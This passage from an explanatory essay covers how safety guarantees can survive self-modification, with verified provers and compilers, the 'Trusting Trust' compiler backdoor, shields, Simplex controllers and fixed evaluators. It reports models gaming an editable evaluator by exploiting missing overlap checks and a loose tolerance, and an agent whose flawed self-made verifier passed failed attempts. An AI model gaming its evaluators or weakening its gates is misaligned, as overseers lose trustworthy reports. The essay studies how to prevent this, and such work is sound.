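The replacements are only as reliable as Level 1 and the program around it, which together form a kernel of about 1,700 lines. In his earlier dissertation, Davis argued informally for the kernel but, as ACL2's *Milawa* page puts it, its correctness was at some level "simply assumed". Davis and Myreen later proved three things with a separate theorem prover, HOL4:

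- Milawa's logic proves only true statements.
- The kernel's code follows that logic.
- Jitawa, the software that runs the kernel, executes the code correctly on a mathematical model of an x86 processor.

Together these results imply that the kernel never reports a false statement as a theorem, whichever checkers someone installs. It may not finish, however, because Jitawa can stop with an error message if it runs out of memory.

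The guarantee still depends on HOL4 being correct and on the processor matching its model, which covers only some of the processor's instructions. Davis and Myreen's earlier 32-bit model went through extensive tests against real hardware, but the 64-bit version used here went through fewer. They also left about 400 lines of Jitawa's startup code unverified and assumed that the input and output routines work correctly.

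The kernel must also run the same checker that the fidelity claim is about. That claim concerns a mathematical definition, but the kernel executes a Lisp program, so the kernel creates both from one definition. Users can't redefine the kernel's functions, and a new checker can't access the command that prints theorems, so it can't simply print a false one. A gate for an AI system would need similar protection from the candidates it evaluates.

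Löb's theorem doesn't block these replacements, because no checker has to prove that everything it can prove is true. The fidelity claim is only that anything provable at Level 2 is also provable at Level 1. A separate proof in HOL4, which uses a stronger logic than Milawa's, shows that what Level 1 proves is true. This proof is needed only once, so further replacements don't require a still stronger logic. HOL4 can't prove its own logic sound in the same way, so people have to trust it for other reasons.

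The new checkers make proofs shorter but can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't in principle. An AI system could safely replace its proof-checking gate in this way any number of times, but it would need a different argument to adopt a stronger logic. The method also requires a property that people can state exactly, such as "accepts only formulas with a Level 1 proof", so it wouldn't work for "gives only safe advice".

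### A compiler that compiles itself

A *compiler* translates source code, which people can read, into machine code that a processor can run. CakeML is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. The proof covers every program the compiler accepts, including its own source code.

The developers used this to make the compiler compile itself inside the theorem prover. Because the compiler exists there as a mathematical function, the prover can work out, step by step, the machine code this function produces for the compiler itself. The general theorem then applies to that machine code. According to the CakeML project's website, the resulting binary "provably implements the compiler itself".

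The binary can then compile other programs outside the prover. The correctness theorem still applies, so each compiled program behaves like its source. If that program is another copy of the compiler, the copy has the same property. Errors don't accumulate, because each translation preserves the behaviour exactly. In 2017, Yong Kiam asked the other developers in *Iterated bootstrap theorem?* whether a single theorem could cover any chosen number of self-compilations, since the existing one covered only the first.

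As with Milawa, the proof takes for granted the theorem prover, the mathematical definition of the programming language, the model of the processor, and the surrounding software that loads the program and handles its input and output. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here either, because the compiler produces no statements about what is true and no proofs about its successor. People used the prover to establish a fact about a translation, which doesn't require the prover to prove its own soundness.

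CakeML's guarantee also doesn't cover a changed compiler. If the developers add an optimisation, they have to prove that it preserves behaviour before the theorem covers the new version. A self-improving AI system differs mainly in that it would usually change the procedure that produces its successor, not just rerun it.

### A flaw that survives every clean rebuild

A flaw can also persist through every generation even though the source code is clean. Ken Thompson described such an attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

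Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so people use the old compiler binary to build the new one. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) summarises an attack in which someone alters the binary so that it produces malicious versions of certain programs, including itself. The altered binary may add a backdoor when it compiles a login program, and it adds its own alteration again when it compiles a new compiler. Reading the source code of either program reveals nothing wrong, and recompiling everything from that source doesn't help, because the altered binary does the recompiling.

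Thompson tried this on a real system and could log in with full privileges without a password. The victims didn't notice, even when they examined the machine code, because the altered compiler had also tampered with the tool they used to examine it.

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a way to detect the attack. Suppose we suspect a compiler binary A, whose source code is s, and we also have an unrelated compiler T:

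1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, X.
2. Compile s again with X to get another compiler, Y.
3. Check whether Y is identical to A, bit for bit.

X will normally differ from A, because T generates different machine code. But if nobody has tampered with anything, X and A both do what s specifies, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with A produces A again, because that is how its makers built it. Compiling s with X therefore also produces A, so Y is identical to A. If A contains a hidden alteration that isn't in s, Y won't contain it, and the two will differ.

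Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof. If the two binaries match and certain assumptions hold, then A corresponds to its source code. In outline, the assumptions require that:

- T translates s correctly, so it must not contain an attack that affects s;
- the compiler described by s always gives the same output for the same input;
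- the makers really did build A from s in the way they claim;
- the computers and tools used for the test are not themselves compromised.

T may be slow or have bugs that don't affect s. Wheeler later looked for redundant assumptions. According to his page for the dissertation, he showed for all but one assumption that it doesn't follow from the others.

A mismatch could come from a harmless difference, such as a time stamp in the binary, so it doesn't prove that there was an attack. The binaries can also match when the compiler is unsafe, because any malicious code in s will be in both of them. Someone has to find that code by reading s.

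CakeML's developers avoid the problem for their own compiler by having the theorem prover work out the machine code, so no earlier compiler binary produces it. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out in principle, because the prover itself runs as a compiled program.

Subliminal learning in neural networks is a related problem. As with Thompson's compiler, a trait comes from the system that produces the next generation and isn't visible in the material people can inspect. But nobody programs the neural network to pass the trait on.

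Diverse double-compiling doesn't transfer well to neural networks. Two networks that start from different parameters will end up with different weights even if they train on identical data, so comparing them bit for bit would be useless. Developers could instead have an unrelated model generate the training data and compare how the resulting networks behave. This test may reveal an inherited trait, but it could easily miss a flaw triggered by one rare input.

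### Software that drifts away from its specification

Unlike these verified programs, most software has no proof, and its behaviour or design may gradually stop matching what its developers intended. Meir Lehman began formulating "laws of software evolution" in the 1970s to describe such long-term patterns. Two of these laws are that a program in real use must keep changing or become less satisfactory to its users, and that it becomes more complex unless someone works to prevent this.

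The first law is partly about the environment. A program can meet all its users' needs today and fail to meet them in five years, even if its code never changes. Using the program can also change those needs, because people work differently once they have it.

*Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* (2021), a review of the research, defines *architecture erosion* as a divergence, which may grow as changes accumulate, between a program's intended and implemented architecture (its internal design). Suppose the design lets only one part of a program send messages, and that part checks each message first. A programmer in a hurry then adds a line elsewhere that sends a message directly. The program still works, but anyone who assumes that every message is checked is now wrong.

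The evidence for general laws of software evolution is mixed. *The evolution of the laws of software evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed more than 40 years of research and found that studies still commonly disagreed about whether the laws were valid. The laws also changed during that time, which makes it harder to say what a given study has confirmed. Research on architecture erosion has a similar problem, because researchers have used many names and definitions for it. It seems safe to say that programs need maintenance, but this research doesn't provide a rate of decay that we could apply to an AI system.

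The laws also describe human teams, who may take shortcuts because of deadlines or because the original designers have left. A self-modifying system might do the same if its gate rewards only visible performance, but the evidence from software doesn't show how often it would.

A machine-checked proof can catch some of this drift. If someone had proved that every message passes through the check, the extra line would break the proof, and a gate that required the proof would reject the change. But a proof can't catch changes outside the program. The checker would still accept the proof for seL4 if the processor didn't match the model or if the specification no longer described what people needed.

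## Guarantees that rest on a part left unmodified

Some guarantees survive any number of changes because one part of the system never changes. The proof is a short induction. Let P be the certified property, and suppose that:

1. The first generation has P.
2. If a generation has P and the gate accepts a change to it, the next generation also has P.
3. Every change goes through this gate, and no change alters the gate.

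Then the second generation has P, therefore the third does, and so on, so P is an invariant.

Suppose the fifth accepted change replaces the gate. Generation 6 still has P, because the old gate accepted it. But line 2 covers only the old gate, so it doesn't establish that generation 7 has P. To continue the induction, someone has to prove line 2 for the new gate before installing it, as Milawa requires for each new proof checker.

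If the specification changes instead, line 1 fails. Suppose a robot that was certified to avoid walls must now also keep half a metre away from people. Nobody has shown that the current generation does this, so someone has to certify it again and add a test for the new property to the gate.

A change in the environment is harder to notice. P usually has a condition attached, such as "on any floor that fits our model, the robot stays out of the obstacles". If the floor becomes slippery, all three lines are still true and the gate still makes correct decisions about the model, but the conclusion no longer applies to the real floor.

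### Changes that bring their own proof

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1996 as a way for an operating system to run programs from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program must attach a proof that the program obeys it. The system then derives a logical statement from the program itself which, if true, implies that the program is safe. For example, if an instruction reads byte i of a packet with n bytes, the statement includes 0 ≤ i < n. A small fixed checker confirms that the attached proof establishes this statement.

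If someone alters the program afterwards, the statement to be proved changes too. The checker then rejects the program unless the old proof still proves the new statement, in which case the altered program is also safe. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the supplier being trustworthy, and the supplier could be an earlier generation of the same system.

Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that decide which network data an application receives. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds. After that, the filters ran at full speed, faster than filters that had to check their own memory access while running. Finding the proofs takes the most effort. A self-modifying system would have to find one for every change, and the gate would reject any good change that came without a proof.

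The guarantee also depends on the checker being correct and the processor behaving as the policy describes. Keeping the checker small, as in verified provers, helps with the first. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which exploit the way processors run instructions early on a guess and discard the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work can leave traces that reveal secret data. A program with a valid proof that it never reads outside its own memory could still leak other data, because the proof's model of the processor left out the guessing.

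### A simple controller in reserve

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a complex controller, such as a large neural network. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), engineers instead verify a much simpler controller and keep it as a backup. At every step, a switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after one more action by the complex one. If not, the simple controller takes over.

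Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s, and the simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². The switch checks every tenth of a second, and the complex controller can accelerate by at most 2 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle covers 1.01 metres before the next check and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.4 metres to stop. The switch must therefore give control to the simple controller once the wall is less than about 11.4 metres away.

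This calculation allows for the worst the complex controller could do, so the guarantee holds no matter how often that controller is retrained. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), describes a version called the Neural Simplex Architecture, which retrains the learned controller while the system runs and then gives control back to it. If the retraining made the controller worse, the switch would just take over more often.

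This restricts the vehicle to places where the simple controller could bring it to safety. The switch will brake at 11.4 metres even if a skilled driver might have steered around the wall at the last moment, because the simple controller can't steer.

The guarantee also depends on the brakes. If they wear down until they can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², and the complex controller accelerates for one last step at 11.4 metres, the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.6 m/s. This happens even though neither controller has changed and the switch has worked as its designers proved it would.

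### A shield that blocks unsafe actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a guard, which they call a *shield*, from a specification and a rough model of the environment. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe. Either way, the system satisfies the specification during and after training, whatever the learner has learned.

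The shield is computed by treating control as a game against the environment, in which the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system inside that region.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of cells towards a drop, at a speed of zero to three cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by one or keep it, and it then moves that number of cells. We find the winning region by working backwards:

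- With no free cells ahead and a speed of 2, the robot is lost, because even braking to 1 takes it over the edge.
- With two free cells and a speed of 3, it is also lost, because braking to 2 takes it to the previous case.
- With three free cells and a speed of 3, it is safe. It can move two cells, then one, then stop.

The robot therefore needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 free cells to move at speed v. It needs v more if the floor may be slippery enough to make it slide one extra cell every time it moves.

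| Speed for the next step | Free cells needed on a dry floor | Free cells needed on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose the floor is dry, the robot is moving at speed 2 with five free cells ahead, and the learner asks for speed 3. That move would leave the robot two cells from the edge, moving too fast to stop in time. The shield blocks speed 3 and still allows 1 and 2. The shield's table doesn't depend on the learner, so repeatedly retraining the learner doesn't change it.

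The model can be rough, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be *conservative*, meaning it must include everything the real environment might do. This reduces performance. A shield built for the slippery floor makes the robot slow down three cells earlier from top speed, even when the floor is dry. A shield built for the dry floor lets the robot go faster but fails when the floor gets wet. With six free cells, the dry-floor shield allows speed 3. If the robot then slides, it has two cells left at speed 3, which is one of the lost states, so it will go over the edge even if it never slides again.

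A shield also covers only what its specification mentions. This one doesn't mention people, so it would let the robot run over someone standing in the row. The certificate applies to the shield and the learner together. A learner that has always had a shield may never have learned to brake, so a lack of accidents doesn't show that the shield can be safely removed.

### Evaluators that the system cannot edit

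Several recent self-improving systems can't edit the part that scores them. The Statistical Gödel Machine, for example, keeps its evaluator and error budget outside the editable layer. Luo, Bai and colleagues describe two robot systems with the same division. In ENPIRE, coding agents improve a robot's training but can't modify the safety, reset and verification services, which people helped to build beforehand. In RegenHarness, the updater can change a robot agent's task templates and recovery policies but can't weaken the rule for accepting changes. RegenHarness has run on a real four-legged robot, though that test didn't measure whether the revisions helped.

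A fixed evaluator alone doesn't guarantee that the system gets better or stays safe. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, let a language model rewrite nearly all the code of its own harness, starting from a file of 49 lines. Only the interface that calls the model, runs commands and records what happens was off limits, and the graders were outside the harness. But the gate for a new version checked only that:

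- the edits changed nothing outside the harness;
- the edits changed more than the agent's notes;
- the new code stayed within a line limit;
- the harness could complete a task with a mock model.

It didn't require a better score. Two of the four models improved by about five points on held-out tasks, but one, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended below its starting score. The fixed graders showed this decline but could not stop it.

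Some designs let the system edit a local evaluator but keep a second one fixed. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* on the problem of packing circles into a square. They deliberately started with a local evaluator that didn't check whether circles overlapped or crossed the boundary. The model soon found "solutions" that scored 35.46 locally and zero with the fixed evaluator, and the system then added the missing checks. Later, the model exploited an overlap tolerance of 10⁻⁸ where the task allowed only 10⁻¹². After a second repair, the two evaluators agreed for the rest of the run, and the best packing scored 2.636, matching the best known result.

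The system accepts an edit to the local evaluator only if the edit resolves more of the recorded disagreements without breaking cases that already worked. This prevents the model from raising its score by deleting checks. However, the local evaluator is known to be right only on the cases seen so far, as the second exploit showed. The method also needs a fixed evaluator that is always correct, which is realistic for packing circles in a square but not for most questions about safety.

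### A saved verifier that was wrong 91% of the time

Leaving a part unmodified is dangerous if the part was wrong to begin with. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that write control programs for robots. One agent's saved verifier was wrong on 91% of the later attempts it passed, a result cited in the review of physical self-improvement.

In one part of the study, agents practised in simulation without being told their tasks and without an outside judge, so they had to build their own tests of success. In its first session, one agent running Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated this verifier on 16 attempts, of which three had failed, and in those three nothing had moved at all. A test that merely detected movement would have classified all 16 correctly. (The study doesn't say that the verifier worked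 this way, but the calibration couldn't have ruled it out.)

The verifier then reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong on about 636 of them. The agent stopped once the verifier reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session.

The 91% is the share of *passed* attempts that had failed. It isn't the false acceptance rate, which would require knowing how many failed attempts the verifier rejected. It also comes from a single run, which succeeded on 4.6% of its final tests. Two runs with the same setup but without this verifier succeeded on 15.5% and 23.6%. Some of the gap may be luck, since Wang and colleagues found differences of up to 20.9 points between other runs with identical setups. But the attempts that ended too early make it plausible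 that the verifier did real harm.

For its main experiments, the same study used a sealed judge that ran separately from the agent, hid the test scenes and grading rules from it, and ignored its claims of success. Such a judge would probably have exposed the bad verifier quickly. But people can also write bad checkers. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) repaired the success checkers of three simulated robot benchmarks and rescored the same recorded attempts, which changed some verdicts on all three. In one case, the original checker had recorded a failure because of a five-degree turn.

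### When the fixed part falls behind

Even a checker that was good at first may stop being good enough. Luo, Bai and colleagues give the example of a sensor that detects whether a robot has lifted an object. The sensor is a useful test while the robot mostly misses, but once the robot has learned to lift quickly, its typical failure may be to crush the object, which the sensor will count as a success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used to train language models, finds that learned verifiers lose accuracy as the model they judge changes. It makes the same claim about verifiers that compare answers with a reference, but only as a hypothesis.

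Recalibrating the verifier may not help. *DoppelVet* (2026) considers pairs of updates that produce identical readings in a system's own verifier, such as the same rewards and test results. Any gate that uses only those readings must treat both updates alike, whatever its thresholds.

The system may also move to a setting that the fixed part wasn't built for. In the SEAR study, frozen control programs still succeeded 90% of the time under hardware faults that left the main camera in place. When that camera moved, success fell to 9%, because the programs assumed its old position without checking it. A change inside the system can also make the fixed part's assumptions false. Suppose a guard limits a controller's output to 0.5, which means 0.5 metres per second. If retraining rescales the output so that 0.5 means one metre per second, the same guard allows twice the speed.

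Old safeguards can also be too strict. One agent in the study limited its robot arm's reach to 0.49 metres with the gripper vertical, although tilting the gripper would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres. The agent therefore failed on two test scenes that the arm could have reached.

The objection is correct that a fixed guard may lose its value as the system around it improves, but letting the system update its own guard would break the induction. Research on *self-adaptive software*, which changes its own configuration while running, offers a middle course. Engineers traditionally wrote an *assurance case*, a structured argument linking a claim such as "this system is safe" to its evidence, before a system went into use. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, in which monitors check the assumptions behind the argument and a failed assumption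 triggers a response.

Radu Calinescu and colleagues developed a full method for assuring self-adaptive software in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018). Before deployment, engineers verify the part that controls the adaptation and write an assurance case with gaps for evidence they can't have yet. When conditions change, the running system updates its model, searches for a configuration that provably meets the requirements under that model, and fills the gaps with the results. The researchers tried the method on an unmanned underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system.

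For the robot near the drop, the claim "it never goes over the edge" might rest on four supports:

- a proof that the table of permitted speeds is correct for the model;
- measurements showing that the robot never slides more than one extra cell;
- a recent calibration of the position sensor;
- a test that every command goes through the shield.

Unless the learner can bypass the shield, retraining it affects none of these supports, so nobody has to repeat the proof. If a monitor records a slide of two cells, the second support no longer holds. The system should then restrict itself to the lowest speed, or stop, while it computes a new table. With slides of up to two cells, the three speeds need 3, 7 and 12 free cells.

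Some robot systems already keep track of premises in a simple form. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot whose memory may contain advice to avoid its learned controller for certain tasks because earlier attempts failed. When the controller changes, the system marks this advice as unverified for the new version. Luo, Bai and colleagues recommend treating safety evidence the same way and recording which component versions each check covered. They note that nobody has yet tested this over several generations of a physical system that revises its own learning procedure.

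Dynamic assurance still needs a fixed part. Someone has to trust the monitors, the program that checks the new evidence, and the rule for what happens when a premise fails. If the system can rewrite these too, they need assurance of their own. If the new evidence comes from tests, dynamic assurance also needs an error budget.

New evidence can also come too late. The monitor detects that the floor has become more slippery only when the robot slides further than expected, and the first such slide might happen at the edge. Renewing evidence therefore works best for premises that fail gradually, as when brakes wear down, or that the system can test somewhere harmless. For example, the robot could try a few hard stops in the middle of the room each morning before the shield allows it to approach the drop.
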